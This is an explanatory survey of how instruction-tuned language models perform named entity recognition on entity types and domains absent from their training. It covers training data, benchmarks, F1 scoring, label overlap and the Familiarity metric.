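# How instruction-tuned language models handle entity types they were not trained on, and why their accuracy falls

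## Finding entities by instruction: the task, the training and the tests

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as PERSON, ORGANIZATION or DISEASE. It is an early step in turning text into structured records. A recruiter might use it to find the skills and qualifications in job descriptions, and a hospital might use it to find the drugs in its notes. For decades researchers built a separate system for each list of entity types. Since 2023 they have also trained large language models that take the type as part of a written request, so one model can search for any type a user names. These models are good at finding familiar types in familiar kinds of text, but much worse when the types or the texts change. Their accuracy falls partly because of how researchers train them and partly because of how researchers test them.

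*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, explains the task with a line of news, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." Here "U.N." is an organization, "Ekeus" is a person and "Baghdad" is a location, while the other words belong to no entity. An answer gives the span of each mention, meaning the exact stretch of words, and its type.

Their paper describes a 2003 contest in which sixteen systems labelled news text with four types: persons, organizations, locations, and a miscellaneous class for every other name. The data had one word per line, each with a tag. "Ekeus" has a tag meaning "inside a person's name", and "heads" has the tag O, for "outside". At test time, a classic tagger likewise picks one tag for each word from a fixed list. If DISEASE was not on the list during training, the system cannot output it, and its owner has to annotate new text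 and train again. *SLIMER-IT* (Zamai, Rigutini and colleagues, 2024) compares several systems on types absent from training and leaves the classic taggers' scores blank.

A language model has no built-in list of entity types. The user writes the type name in the prompt as ordinary words, and the model outputs its answer as ordinary words too. A user can therefore ask for ENZYME or POEM, and the model may already have learned a good deal about both words from the text used in its first round of training. Only tests can show whether that knowledge leads to correct answers.

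### Instruction tuning and two ways of asking

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and is not especially good at following requests. To address this, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, which is further training on many existing datasets, each rephrased as written instructions. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompt included worked examples.

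Two side experiments by Wei and colleagues matter for NER. When they removed the instructions from training and kept only inputs and outputs, performance on new tasks dropped substantially, so the wording of the request mattered. They also found that instruction tuning made performance on new tasks worse for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspected that learning some 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Many instruction-tuned NER models are about that size, but the finding may not apply to them because they are trained on one task, or a few closely related ones, with many different entity types.

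In *InstructUIE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) applied the method to NER and related tasks, starting from an 11-billion-parameter model that already had general instruction tuning. Their prompt has three parts: an instruction, a list of options and the text. For the example sentence, the instruction could read "Please list all entity words in the text that fit the category", and the options would be person, organization, location and miscellaneous. The correct answer is the single line "organization: U.N.; person: Ekeus; location: Baghdad". If nothing in the text fits any option, the answer is "None".

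Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask about one type at a time in *UniversalNER*. Their model receives the passage and then the question "What describes person in the text?" The correct answer is a list with one item, "Ekeus". For the same question about organizations, the correct list contains "U.N.", and for locations it contains "Baghdad". A question about a type the passage does not contain, such as disease, is an absent-type query, and the correct answer is an empty list.

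If the prompt lists all the entity types, the model reads each passage once, whereas asking about one type at a time takes 17 questions per sentence for a dataset with 17 types. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their model on the all-in-one form and found that it scored 3.3 points lower on average, perhaps because the model had to divide its attention among many types. However, a model asked only about PERSON has no indication that the dataset has a separate type for politicians.

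Later systems vary these two forms. For example, in *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) have the model copy out the whole sentence with a tag after every word. A classic tagger produces the same kind of output, but here the prompt lists the permitted types.

### Where the training examples come from

One source of training data is existing datasets annotated by people. For InstructUIE, Wang and colleagues gathered 32 of them, most of them for NER, covering subjects such as news, tweets, biomedicine, manufacturing and road vehicles. One dataset has about 394,000 training sentences and another about 4,000, so they took at most 10,000 from each. Some datasets mark a single type, such as diseases, and one marks 21. Wang and colleagues also spelled out abbreviated type names and gave one name to types that meant the same thing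 in different datasets. Human annotators work from rules, which makes the labels fairly dependable within a dataset, but the rules differ between datasets, and those differences remain in the merged data.

The other source is model-annotated data, in which a language model writes the labels. The best-known example is Pile-NER, which Zhou and colleagues built to train UniversalNER. They took articles from the Pile, a large public collection of English text drawn from 22 sources, split them into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and sampled about 50,000 passages at random. They then gave each passage to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked it to extract all entities and identify their types. The prompt did not specify which types to look for, so GPT-3.5 chose the type names itself.

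Zhou and colleagues next discarded answers that a program could not parse, entities that were not in English, and catch-all labels such as "miscellaneous". This left 45,889 passages with their answers, containing 240,725 entities of 13,020 types. They turned each type in a passage into a question whose answer was a list of entities. GPT-3.5 had named only types that it found, so none of these lists was empty. They therefore added questions about types absent from a passage, drawing the type names from the rest of the collection.

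The figure of 13,020 counts distinct names, and several names can refer to the same concept. Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024) reused part of the data in *Show Less, Instruct More* and had to merge "organisation" with "organization" and remove further uninformative labels such as "unknown". Even so, Pile-NER's range of types, which includes COUNTY, IMMUNE RESPONSE, INPUT DEVICE and POKEMON, is far wider than anything human annotators have produced. By the same group's count, InstructUIE's merged datasets contain at most 119 types.

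Many projects now mix human and model annotations. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model called CALON, trained on 3.1 million examples from 84 sources, some human-annotated and some model-annotated. The sources still include Pile-NER.

### The usual test sets

Most papers on the subject report results on the same seven test sets, five from the CrossNER collection and two from the MIT collection. Wang and colleagues held all seven out of training when they tested InstructUIE's ability to generalize, and much of the later work did the same.

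Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *CrossNER*, took sentences from Wikipedia on artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and natural science. Software first marked likely entities, one annotator corrected and completed the labels, a second looked for mistakes, and an expert made the final decision. Each subject has some general types, such as PERSON and LOCATION, and some specialized ones. Liu and colleagues wanted to test how well a system trained on news could adapt to a new subject from 100 or 200 labelled sentences. They supplied those sentences for each subject, but zero-shot tests do not use them.

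The MIT sets consist of questions about films and restaurants. Crowd workers wrote and labelled the questions, according to *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification (2020)*, a survey of research on dialogue systems. The language is very different from Wikipedia's. *ProgGen* (2024) gives a sample restaurant query, "where can i get afghan cuisine before 9 a m". In it, "afghan" is labelled CUISINE and "before 9 a m" is labelled HOURS, though neither is a name in the everyday sense.

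The sizes below are those that Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, list for the seven sets.

| Test set | Sentences | Entity types | Mentions per sentence | Some of the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNER AI | 431 | 14 | 4.2 | algorithm, task, researcher |
| CrossNER Literature | 416 | 12 | 5.4 | book, poem, writer |
| CrossNER Music | 465 | 13 | 7.1 | album, band, music genre |
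| CrossNER Politics | 650 | 9 | 6.5 | politician, election, political party |
| CrossNER Science | 543 | 17 | 5.7 | enzyme, theory, astronomical object |
| MIT Movie | about 2,400 | 12 | 2.2 | director, plot, actor |
| MIT Restaurant | about 1,500 | 8 | 2.1 | cuisine, hours, amenity |

Papers usually quote the plain average of the seven scores, which gives 416 sentences about literature the same weight as some 2,400 film queries. The sets remain in use. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-NER*, tested their system on CrossNER in May 2026, and still called zero-shot NER "brittle under domain and schema shifts". (A schema is the set of types a dataset uses, with their definitions.)

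### What "new" can mean

A test can differ from training in the kind of text, in the type names, or in the concept a name stands for. These often change together, but they are separate difficulties.

The Italian experiments in *SLIMER-IT* test the effects of new text and new type names separately. Zamai and colleagues trained models on news, with only the types PERSON, ORGANIZATION and LOCATION. They first tested the models on fiction and political speeches with the same three types, so that only the kind of text was new. They then used another dataset from the same broad news domain, where the text was similar but the types were new, such as ANIMAL, DISEASE and FOOD.

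A change in the concept is harder to spot, because the name can stay the same. In CrossNER's politics set, annotators label a politician as POLITICIAN and keep PERSON for everyone else, a rule that can't be inferred from the word "person". A model that has seen thousands of examples of PERSON will give a senator that label, and the scoring will count it wrong. *PromptNER* (2023) points to a similar shift in what counts as an entity at all: "deep learning" is one in the AI set, but "polling", an equally abstract method, is not one in the politics set. The restaurant queries depart further from the usual meaning of a label. In "take me to the closest slurpee", another of the samples in *ProgGen*, the label LOCATION belongs to the word "closest". A model that learned LOCATION from places such as Baghdad may never have seen the label used this way.

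A familiar type can also appear under a new name. Golde and colleagues note that one dataset may use CORPORATION where another uses ORGANIZATION. A type is therefore properly "unseen" only if the training data does not include it under that name or an equivalent one.

Researchers use "zero-shot" for all of these situations. Golde and colleagues define zero-shot NER as recognizing specific types without any training examples. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset for the same kind of task. No model trained for NER could meet that standard. In practice the term often means only that the test dataset was kept out of training, even though many of its types occur in the training data. In the 2026 CALON paper, Wang and colleagues head their results table "Zero-shot NER" but write that every entity type they test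 occurs by name in their training data, so their tests measure transfer to new domains and annotation guidelines.

A test dataset may not be unseen even in the weakest sense. The same paper reports that the released version of InstructUIE was trained on both MIT datasets, unlike the version in the original zero-shot experiment, so the released model's MIT scores are in-domain. Even when the datasets were held out of training, we can't tell from a low average on CrossNER and MIT alone whether unfamiliar text, unfamiliar names or unfamiliar rules caused it.

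### How a score comes about

The scores themselves rest on two simple ratios. Precision is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the mentions in the answer key that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under strict F1, a prediction is correct only if both the type and the span match the answer key exactly. Papers on the subject mostly report the "micro" version, which adds up the counts over all types and sentences before dividing, so common types weigh more than rare ones.

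Suppose a model reads the sentence about Ekeus and returns four answers: "Ekeus" as PERSON, "Baghdad" as LOCATION, "official" as PERSON and "U.N. official" as ORGANIZATION. The first two are correct. "Official" is not in the answer key, and "U.N. official" is one word too long. Precision is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Recall is 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 is 0.571, which papers usually write as 57.1.

Strict F1 counts the extra word in "U.N. official" as two errors, a wrong prediction and a missed "U.N." If the model had predicted no organizations, it would have had two correct answers out of three and an F1 of 66.7. If it had left out the extra word, F1 would have been 85.7. A nearly correct answer therefore scores lower than no answer, which is one way strict F1 can mislead about how well a model recognizes entities.

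Scores reported as "strict F1" are also calculated in different ways. Zamai and colleagues, in their English experiments, count each distinct piece of text once per passage, so a model that finds "Baghdad" once need not find its other mentions in that passage. For CALON, Wang and colleagues require the exact position of every mention. Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in InstructUIE's original scoring script, which inserted a placeholder entity called NONE into passages without entities and included it in the calculation. When they rescored the released model, its average over 20 datasets was 81.16, compared with 85.19 in the original paper.

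## How large the gap is

The cleanest way to measure the gap is to test the same model on the same test set, with and without training on that dataset. Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter UniversalNER model, trained only on Pile-NER, reached a strict F1 of 42.4 on MIT Movie and 31.7 on MIT Restaurant. After further training on 20 human-annotated datasets, including the two MIT sets, it scored 90.2 and 82.4, gains of about 48 and 51 points.

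The extra training added many kinds of human annotations, not only those for films and restaurants. Zhou and colleagues trained two other versions of the model on human-annotated datasets but held out MIT and CrossNER, which helps separate these effects.

| Training data of the 7B model | MIT Movie | MIT Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-NER only | 42.4 | 31.7 |
| Human-annotated datasets, without MIT and CrossNER | 54.2 | 16.0 |
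| Pile-NER, then human-annotated datasets without MIT and CrossNER | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| Pile-NER, then 20 human-annotated datasets including MIT | 90.2 | 82.4 |

Adding human annotations from other datasets to Pile-NER raised the film score by 19 points, but the restaurant score by only 3.5. The remaining 29 points for film and 47 for restaurants came only when the training data included the MIT sets. The prompt in the last row also named the dataset, which is one other small advantage.

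The gap was smaller for B2NER-7B, which Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Boundaries*. They trained it on datasets whose conflicting type definitions they had first reconciled. It scored 90.8 on MIT Movie and 83.7 on MIT Restaurant when its training included them, and 70.2 and 56.8 when it did not. They report that the held-out version had not seen any of the types in either set. These gaps of 21 points for films and 27 for restaurants are roughly half of UniversalNER's. Some of the improvement may come from the clearer names that Yang and colleagues gave the types in the test sets. GPT-4, which they did not train, averaged 60.1 on the usual seven test sets with the new names and 53.0 without them.

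### Averages over many datasets

Papers more often compare averages. UniversalNER-7B averages 84.8 on the 20 datasets when its training includes them. On the seven held-out datasets, it averages 53.4 when trained on Pile-NER alone and 61.8 with human annotations added. B2NER-7B averages 83.9 on the same 20 datasets and 69.8 on the seven. The gap is therefore 23 to 31 points for UniversalNER and 14 for B2NER.

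The scores being compared come from different groups of datasets, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of new entity types. The 20 datasets include both MIT sets but none of the five CrossNER sets. The seven may also be harder or easier than the 20 for other reasons, so the gap could overstate or understate that effect.

*A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairer comparison because it lists scores on the same 20 datasets for models trained on them and for versions that were not.

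| Model | With training on the 20 datasets | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalNER-7B | 84.8 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| GLiNER-L | 82.9 | 47.8 | 35.1 |
| ReasoningNER-8B | 85.2 | 56.8 | 28.4 |

UniversalNER's gap is 39 points, wider than it appears from the usual averages. When trained only on Pile-NER, the model scores 45.7 on the 20 datasets and 53.4 on the seven, so the seven are easier for a model trained on neither group.

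*GLiNER* (2023) introduced a compact model that was trained on Pile-NER, as UniversalNER was, but does not generate its answers as text. Its gap is nearly as large as UniversalNER's, so the problem is not limited to models that generate text. Huang and colleagues' ReasoningNER writes out its reasoning before it answers and has the smallest gap of the three.

BERT-base, a much smaller and older model, averages 80.1 across the 20 datasets when it is trained separately on each one. That is 23 points higher than the best score in the table for a model not trained on these datasets.

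### Differences between datasets

The gap averages 39 points but varies widely between datasets. On FindVehicle, a set of vehicle descriptions, UniversalNER-7B scores 98.3 with training on the dataset and 22.2 without it, a gap of 76 points. On Broad Twitter, a set of tweets, the scores are 81.3 and 67.9, a gap of 13 points.

*GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow annotation guidelines in its prompt. Its training data came mostly from news and biomedicine. The table compares its zero-shot scores with those of UniversalNER-7B on the same datasets.

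| Dataset | Kind of text | UniversalNER-7B, trained on the dataset | UniversalNER-7B, Pile-NER only | GoLLIE-7B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FabNER | Manufacturing research | 81.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| HarveyNER | Tweets, with detailed locations | 74.2 | 18.2 | 37.3 |
| MIT Restaurant | Spoken-style queries | 82.4 | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| MIT Movie | Spoken-style queries | 90.2 | 42.4 | 63.0 |
| Broad Twitter | Tweets | 81.3 | 67.9 | 49.5 |
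| MultiNERD | Mostly Wikipedia | 93.7 | 59.3 | 76.0 |

UniversalNER outscores GoLLIE by 57 points on FabNER, 37 on HarveyNER and 18 on MultiNERD, three datasets that UniversalNER was trained on and GoLLIE was not. The two systems also have different base models, prompts and other training data, so these gaps are only a rough guide to what GoLLIE would gain from training on each dataset. GoLLIE does much better than the Pile-NER model on MultiNERD and much worse on Broad Twitter, so the size of the gap depends on the combination of model and dataset.

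FabNER and HarveyNER remain difficult for newer models. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) tests four sizes of a later GLiNER model without training them on the test datasets. They score between 76.6 and 80.0 on WikiNeural, a Wikipedia dataset, but only 22.4 to 24.3 on FabNER and 10.6 to 15.0 on HarveyNER. The paper attributes the low scores to "inherent task difficulty rather than model limitations", since larger models improved little. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores of models trained on the dataset they are tested on. UniversalNER-7B reaches 81.9 on FabNER, and BERT-base reaches 82.3 on HarveyNER. A model can find the entities quite reliably once it has seen examples of what the annotators wanted, so the untrained models lack something they could have learned from those examples.

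Size alone did not help GoLLIE much either. Sainz and colleagues also trained a version with 34 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the smaller model. It scored 26.3 on FabNER, 1.5 points higher than the smaller model.

Some of the gap appears even when the types are familiar. PERSON, ORGANIZATION and LOCATION are among the most frequent types in Pile-NER, and they are three of the four types in the 2003 news dataset. UniversalNER-7B scores 72.2 on the news dataset when trained only on Pile-NER and 93.3 after training on the news dataset. Unfamiliar type names can hardly explain this 21-point difference.

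A small experiment in Wang's (2025) master's thesis, *LLMs for Biomedical NER*, shows a similar effect. Wang trained LLaMA3-8B to find diseases in one collection of medical abstracts and then tested it on another. Strict F1 fell from 65.9 to 55.6, although the entity type was the same. It fell further, to 49.4, when Wang removed test sentences with diseases seen in training. The same steps with chemicals gave smaller drops, from 67.8 to 64.8 and then 59.8. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Wang tried to replicate an earlier study with another model and got far lower scores than the original. But the direction is plausible, and it suggests that models trained on a dataset benefit partly from having seen the same names before.

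The gap also depends on the language of the text. Yang and colleagues tested B2NER-7B, whose NER training data is in English and Chinese, on a held-out multilingual dataset. It scored 54.8 in English and 36.6 in German, while a baseline trained on the dataset scored 62.7 and 64.6. The gap is about 8 points in English and 28 in German. The English gap is small partly because the baseline does not score very high, so a small gap does not always mean that a model performs well on a dataset it was not trained on.

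### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, general-purpose models have become much better at the task without being trained specifically for it. On the usual seven test sets, Huang and colleagues list an average of 47.5 for GPT-3.5 and 60.1 for GPT-4. Two newer open models that reason before answering scored higher with a plain prompt. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.0, and Qwen3-8B averaged 65.4. Qwen3-8B is about the size of UniversalNER-7B, but it scored higher than UniversalNER's best held-out average of 61.8.

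Kim and Yoon (2026), in *DiZiNER*, tested GPT-5 mini on 13 datasets. It averaged 62.3 with a plain prompt and 68.4 with their method, which repeatedly rewrites the instructions. On the same datasets, GPT-3.5 averages 37.1, and UniversalNER-7B, which was trained on them, averages 86.6. The gap between a general model with a plain prompt and a trained specialist thus fell from about 50 points to 24.

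GPT-5 mini averaged 69.3 on the five CrossNER datasets and scored 73.3 on MIT Movie and 58.5 on MIT Restaurant. Its average across these seven commonly used datasets was 68.3, 8 points higher than GPT-4's.

Progress is uneven across datasets. GPT-5 mini scores 73.0 on a dataset of gene names, only 9 points below the trained UniversalNER, and 81.8 on the 2003 news dataset, about 12 points below. On FabNER it scores 29.5, which is 52 points below. UniversalNER, GoLLIE and the later GLiNER models all scored between 22 and 25 on FabNER without training on it, so about two years of progress in general-purpose models raised the score by roughly 5 points. On OntoNotes, a large collection of mostly news, the score rose from UniversalNER's 27.8 to GPT-5 mini's 63.8.

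These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-5 mini was trained on. The test sets have been public for years, so some of their sentences and labels may be in that text. "Unseen type" therefore has no clear meaning for such a model, and "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contained no labelled examples. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about contamination for the standard tests in general. Second, Kim and Yoon used a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what general models can now do than as their limit.

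### A clinical test with 113 types

The gap can still be very large when the list of types is long and specialized. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine open models on Japanese case reports about rare and intractable diseases, labeled with 113 types. Many of these types make fine distinctions, such as whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else, and whether the text affirms or denies it. Each test sentence contains about 35 mentions, compared with 4 to 7 in CrossNER.

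Han and colleagues mainly report relaxed F1, which requires the right type but accepts a span that contains the correct one or is contained in it. This is more lenient than the strict F1 used in the rest of this section. Even so, the best zero-shot model, MedGemma-27B, which has extra medical training, scored 0.337, or 33.7 on the scale used above. Its score fell to 21.8 when the span had to match exactly.

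The researchers then fine-tuned all nine models on 1,672 sentences from the same collection. The eight models with at least 13 billion parameters reached relaxed F1 scores between 88.2 and 91.4. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reached 83.3, slightly below two BERT models that scored 83.6 and 84.1.

| Model | Relaxed F1, zero-shot | Relaxed F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 33.7 | 90.8 |
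| Gemma-3-27B | 31.9 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 | 91.4 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 3.8 | 88.2 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B | 1.7 | 83.3 |

Han and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to fine-tuning, because the two conditions also differed in their settings. For example, most of the fine-tuned models could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the zero-shot models only 3,072. The token limit probably accounts for little of the gap. When the researchers cut it to 900 for the fine-tuned models, which truncated the answers for about a fifth of the sentences, the eight larger models still scored between 81.7 and 83.0.

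The study also makes it less likely that formatting errors explain the gap. If the models had found the right entities but written them in the wrong format, forcing them to use the correct format should have raised their scores. For seven of the nine models, it changed the score by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The other two, which write out their reasoning first, did worse when the format rules also applied to the reasoning.

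A lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem either. MedGemma-27B scored only 1.8 points higher than the general model Gemma-3-27B without fine-tuning, and another medical model, Med42-70B, scored 13.7 points lower than its general counterpart. Newer or larger models did no better. Qwen3.6-35B scored 30.0 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 26.5. The model has to guess a great deal from a prompt that lists labels such as "state-others" and "value-patient", whereas the training sentences show how the annotators used those labels.

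### Possible causes

Training on a dataset familiarizes a model with its text, type names and annotation rules, and often with entity names that reappear in the test set. The scores can't show how much each of these contributes to accuracy.

The cause could be the model's training on other data. The model may have learned to rely on the type name and pay little attention to the definition. Its training datasets may have used the same name for different things, or a few common types may have made up most of the examples. If another language model wrote the labels, the model may have learned the mistakes in them. It may also have had too little practice recognizing when a passage contains nothing of the requested type.

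The tests can also make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. A held-out score overstates how well the model handles new types if many of the supposedly new ones were already in the training data, and understates it if the scoring rejects answers that a reasonable reader would accept.

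## How many "unseen" types were in the training data

Even when researchers hold CrossNER and MIT out of training, the entity types in them may still occur in the training data. While developing SLIMER, a 7-billion-parameter model whose prompt includes a definition and guidelines for the requested type, Zamai and colleagues counted 55 different types in the seven usual test sets and found 52 of them (95%) in Pile-NER. Three well-known systems were trained on Pile-NER. They are UniversalNER, GLiNER, and GNER, the model by Ding and colleagues that copies out the sentence with a tag after every word.

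| Test set | Types counted | Also in Pile-NER | Also in GoLLIE's training data | Also in SLIMER's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Movie | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| MIT Restaurant | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| CrossNER AI | 13 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| CrossNER Literature | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| CrossNER Music | 12 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| CrossNER Politics | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| CrossNER Science | 16 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| All seven, each type counted once | 55 | 52 (95%) | 12 (22%) | 4 (7%) |

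(Each CrossNER set has one type fewer here than in the earlier list of test sets, most likely because this count leaves out the catch-all "miscellaneous" class.)

For UniversalNER, GLiNER and GNER, the usual tests therefore contain almost no new types and mainly measure transfer to unfamiliar text and annotation rules.

SLIMER's 7% is the result of deliberate filtering. Zamai and colleagues took the Pile-NER types with at least 100 examples, merged duplicates and removed every type that occurs in the test sets except PERSON, LOCATION, ORGANIZATION and COUNTRY, which left 391 types. Those four probably account for more than 7% of the mentions in the tests, because people and places come up in most subjects.

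The count depends on when two types are treated as the same. In *ZERONER*, Cocchieri, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2025) compared Pile-NER with three other benchmarks, which cover general text, biomedical abstracts and Indian court judgments. Of the 24 types in their development and test data, 22 had a match in Pile-NER under rules that accept partial matches, such as "immigration judge" for "judge", but only 11 had exactly the same name. The label overlap, or share of test types that also occur in training, is therefore 92% by the loose rule and 46% by the strict one. Cocchieri and colleagues call a test "hard" zero-shot only if the training and test data share no types, and they describe most earlier work as "soft".

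The soft version is still in use. In 2026, Cai and colleagues trained their system on Pile-NER and a collection that merges 33 existing benchmarks, then reported its CrossNER results as zero-shot. By the count above, Pile-NER alone covers all but one of CrossNER's types.

The overlap figures do not measure how many points a model gains from having seen a type. UniversalNER has 95% overlap and averages 53.4 on the seven sets when trained on Pile-NER alone, while GoLLIE has 22% overlap and averages 58.4. B2NER, whose developers report no overlap with the MIT types, scores higher on both MIT sets than the 7-billion-parameter GNER. These models also differ in many ways other than their training types, so measuring the effect of overlap requires holding more of those differences constant.

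### How much familiar types help

Golde and colleagues trained the same model, GLiNER, on five different datasets and scored each test type separately. GLiNER is a small encoder, not an instruction-tuned large language model. It converts the type names and candidate spans into vectors (lists of numbers) and finds the pairs that match. A large language model learns far more about words before its NER training begins, so it may depend less on having seen a particular type.

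Two of the five datasets, NERetrieve and LitSet, take their labels from knowledge bases, structured collections of facts such as Wikidata. The labels in the other three, NuNER, Pile-NER and AskNews, come from language models. Golde and colleagues trained on each dataset for 60,000 steps, with eight examples per step, so that larger datasets did not get more training. AskNews was an exception because they followed its creators in using it to train the NuNER model further. They repeated every run with three random seeds and tested on the seven usual test sets.

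Test types that also occurred in the training data scored higher than types that did not. The only exception was LitSet, where unseen types did better than seen types with fewer than 100 training mentions. LitSet is derived from data for linking names to database entries, and many of the entities in its sentences have no label. A model trained on it therefore sees many examples in which ignoring an entity counts as correct.

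Among the types that did occur in training, F1 rose with the number of mentions, roughly according to this formula:

F1 = a + b × log10(number of training mentions)

The slope b was between 0.04 and 0.08, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ten times as many mentions went with a gain of 4 to 8 points. F1 rises by that much between 100 and 1,000 mentions, and by the same amount again between 1,000 and 10,000. Golde and colleagues saw no point at which the benefit stopped.

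The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, Pile-NER, NuNER and AskNews cover so many of the test types that few unseen ones remain for comparison. If only three types are missing, as in the SLIMER count for Pile-NER, their average depends heavily on which three they are. Second, common types may be easier to recognize regardless of how often they appear in training. PERSON has many training mentions, but names of people are also fairly easy to recognize, and the formula does not separate the effect of training frequency from that of ease of recognition.

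A newer analysis found a much weaker relationship. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, CALON, on data that included every type name they tested. They divided 150 test types into thirds by number of training mentions. CALON's average F1 was 58.8 for the rarest third, 54.8 for the middle third and 61.3 for the most frequent third. The rank correlation between mentions and F1 was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

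This conflicts with the earlier result less than it may appear to. "Rare" types in CALON's data have up to 13,400 mentions, and the most frequent third starts at about 78,000, less than six times as many. With a slope of 0.04, that difference would produce a gap of about 3 points, which variation in difficulty between types could easily hide. Wang and colleagues also found correlations of 0.10 for InstructUIE, 0.16 for GoLLIE and 0.21 for GNER, but they used the counts from CALON's training data for all the models. GNER's higher correlation may therefore show only that frequent types tend to be easier.

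### Measuring familiarity

A yes-or-no count treats HUMAN and PERSON as different types and ignores how often each occurs. Golde and colleagues therefore proposed Familiarity, a metric that compares each test type with all the training types. It measures label shift, or how much the training and test types differ in meaning and frequency.

Suppose the test type is ENZYME, and the training data contains two mentions of PROTEIN, five of CHEMICAL and a hundred of COUNTY. A separate language model turns each type name into a vector, and the metric compares these vectors by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, and around 0 or below if the names have little in common. In this example, the similarities to ENZYME are 0.8 for PROTEIN, 0.3 for CHEMICAL and −0.1 for COUNTY. The metric replaces negative values with 0, so COUNTY gets 0.

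Each similarity then enters a list as many times as the type has mentions: 0.8 twice, 0.3 five times and 0 a hundred times. The metric sorts the list from highest to lowest and keeps the top K values. With K = 4, they are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The final step is a weighted average in which the value at position k has the weight 1/k:

Familiarity = (0.8/1 + 0.8/2 + 0.3/3 + 0.3/4) / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 1.375 / 2.083 = 0.66

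The unweighted average would be 0.55. The weighted score is higher because the closest matches count more. With four mentions of PROTEIN instead of two, the score would be 0.8, and further mentions would not change it.

Golde and colleagues set K to 1,000 and averaged the result over all test types. At that setting, the first 100 positions carry 69% of the weight, so a test type with 100 training mentions under its own name scores at least 0.69, even if nothing else in the training data resembles it.

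| Training set | Distinct types | Familiarity | Average F1 on the seven sets | Correlation of Familiarity and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | about 500 | 0.563 | 28.7 | 0.52 |
| LitSet | 242,900 | 0.695 | 38.0 | 0.34 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 0.893 | 55.1 | 0.30 |
| Pile-NER | 12,600 | 0.887 | 56.8 | 0.31 |
| AskNews | 12,600 | 0.899 | 58.5 | 0.46 |

The three datasets with the highest Familiarity also gave the best F1, by a wide margin. NERetrieve gave the worst F1, although it has about 75 times as many sentences as Pile-NER. But there are only five datasets, and they also differ in label quality. LitSet contains more than 80% of the test types by name but still produced a weak model.

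The last column shows how well Familiarity accounts for differences in F1 between test types when the training set stays the same. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 9% of the variation in F1, and one of 0.52 to about 27%. Most of the difference between easy and hard types therefore comes from other factors.

One reason is that the metric compares type names, not what annotators mean by them. Zamai and colleagues point out that TITLE refers to titles of nobility in Pile-NER but to film titles in MIT Movie. Familiarity treats the two as a perfect match, as does a simple count of shared names. Familiarity also doesn't account for what a model learned before its NER training. Golde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters more for large language models than for GLiNER. The scores also depend on the model that makes the vectors. With BERT, NERetrieve's score rises from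 0.563 to 0.823, so scores are comparable only if the same model made the vectors.

Golde and colleagues also used the similarities to run a better-controlled experiment, in which all the labels in a comparison came from the same dataset. They trained GLiNER separately on the training types closest to any test type, those in the middle and those furthest away. With NuNER, F1 was 42.5 for the closest types, 30.9 for the middle and 23.7 for the furthest. With Pile-NER, it was 43.5, 26.2 and 29.8. A second way of selecting the types gave similar results. Across all four comparisons, F1 was 12 to 19 points higher for the closest types than for the furthest.

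Training on the furthest types in Pile-NER produced a better model than training on those in the middle, the opposite of what the metric predicts. This is probably because the selections differed in size. The researchers took the furthest 5% of types but only 1% from the middle, so the model trained on distant types had about five times as many to learn from, and that variety may have made up for some of the distance.

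A model can also do fairly well with no overlap. Cocchieri and colleagues trained a small BERT-based model, ZeroNER, after removing every label that matched a type in their three benchmarks and every type with a nearly identical description. Its average F1 was 39, the same as that of the best GLiNER model, whose training data included nearly all the types. ZeroNER scored 15 points higher than GLiNER on general text and 14 lower on biomedical text. ZeroNER received a description of each type while GLiNER received only the name, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

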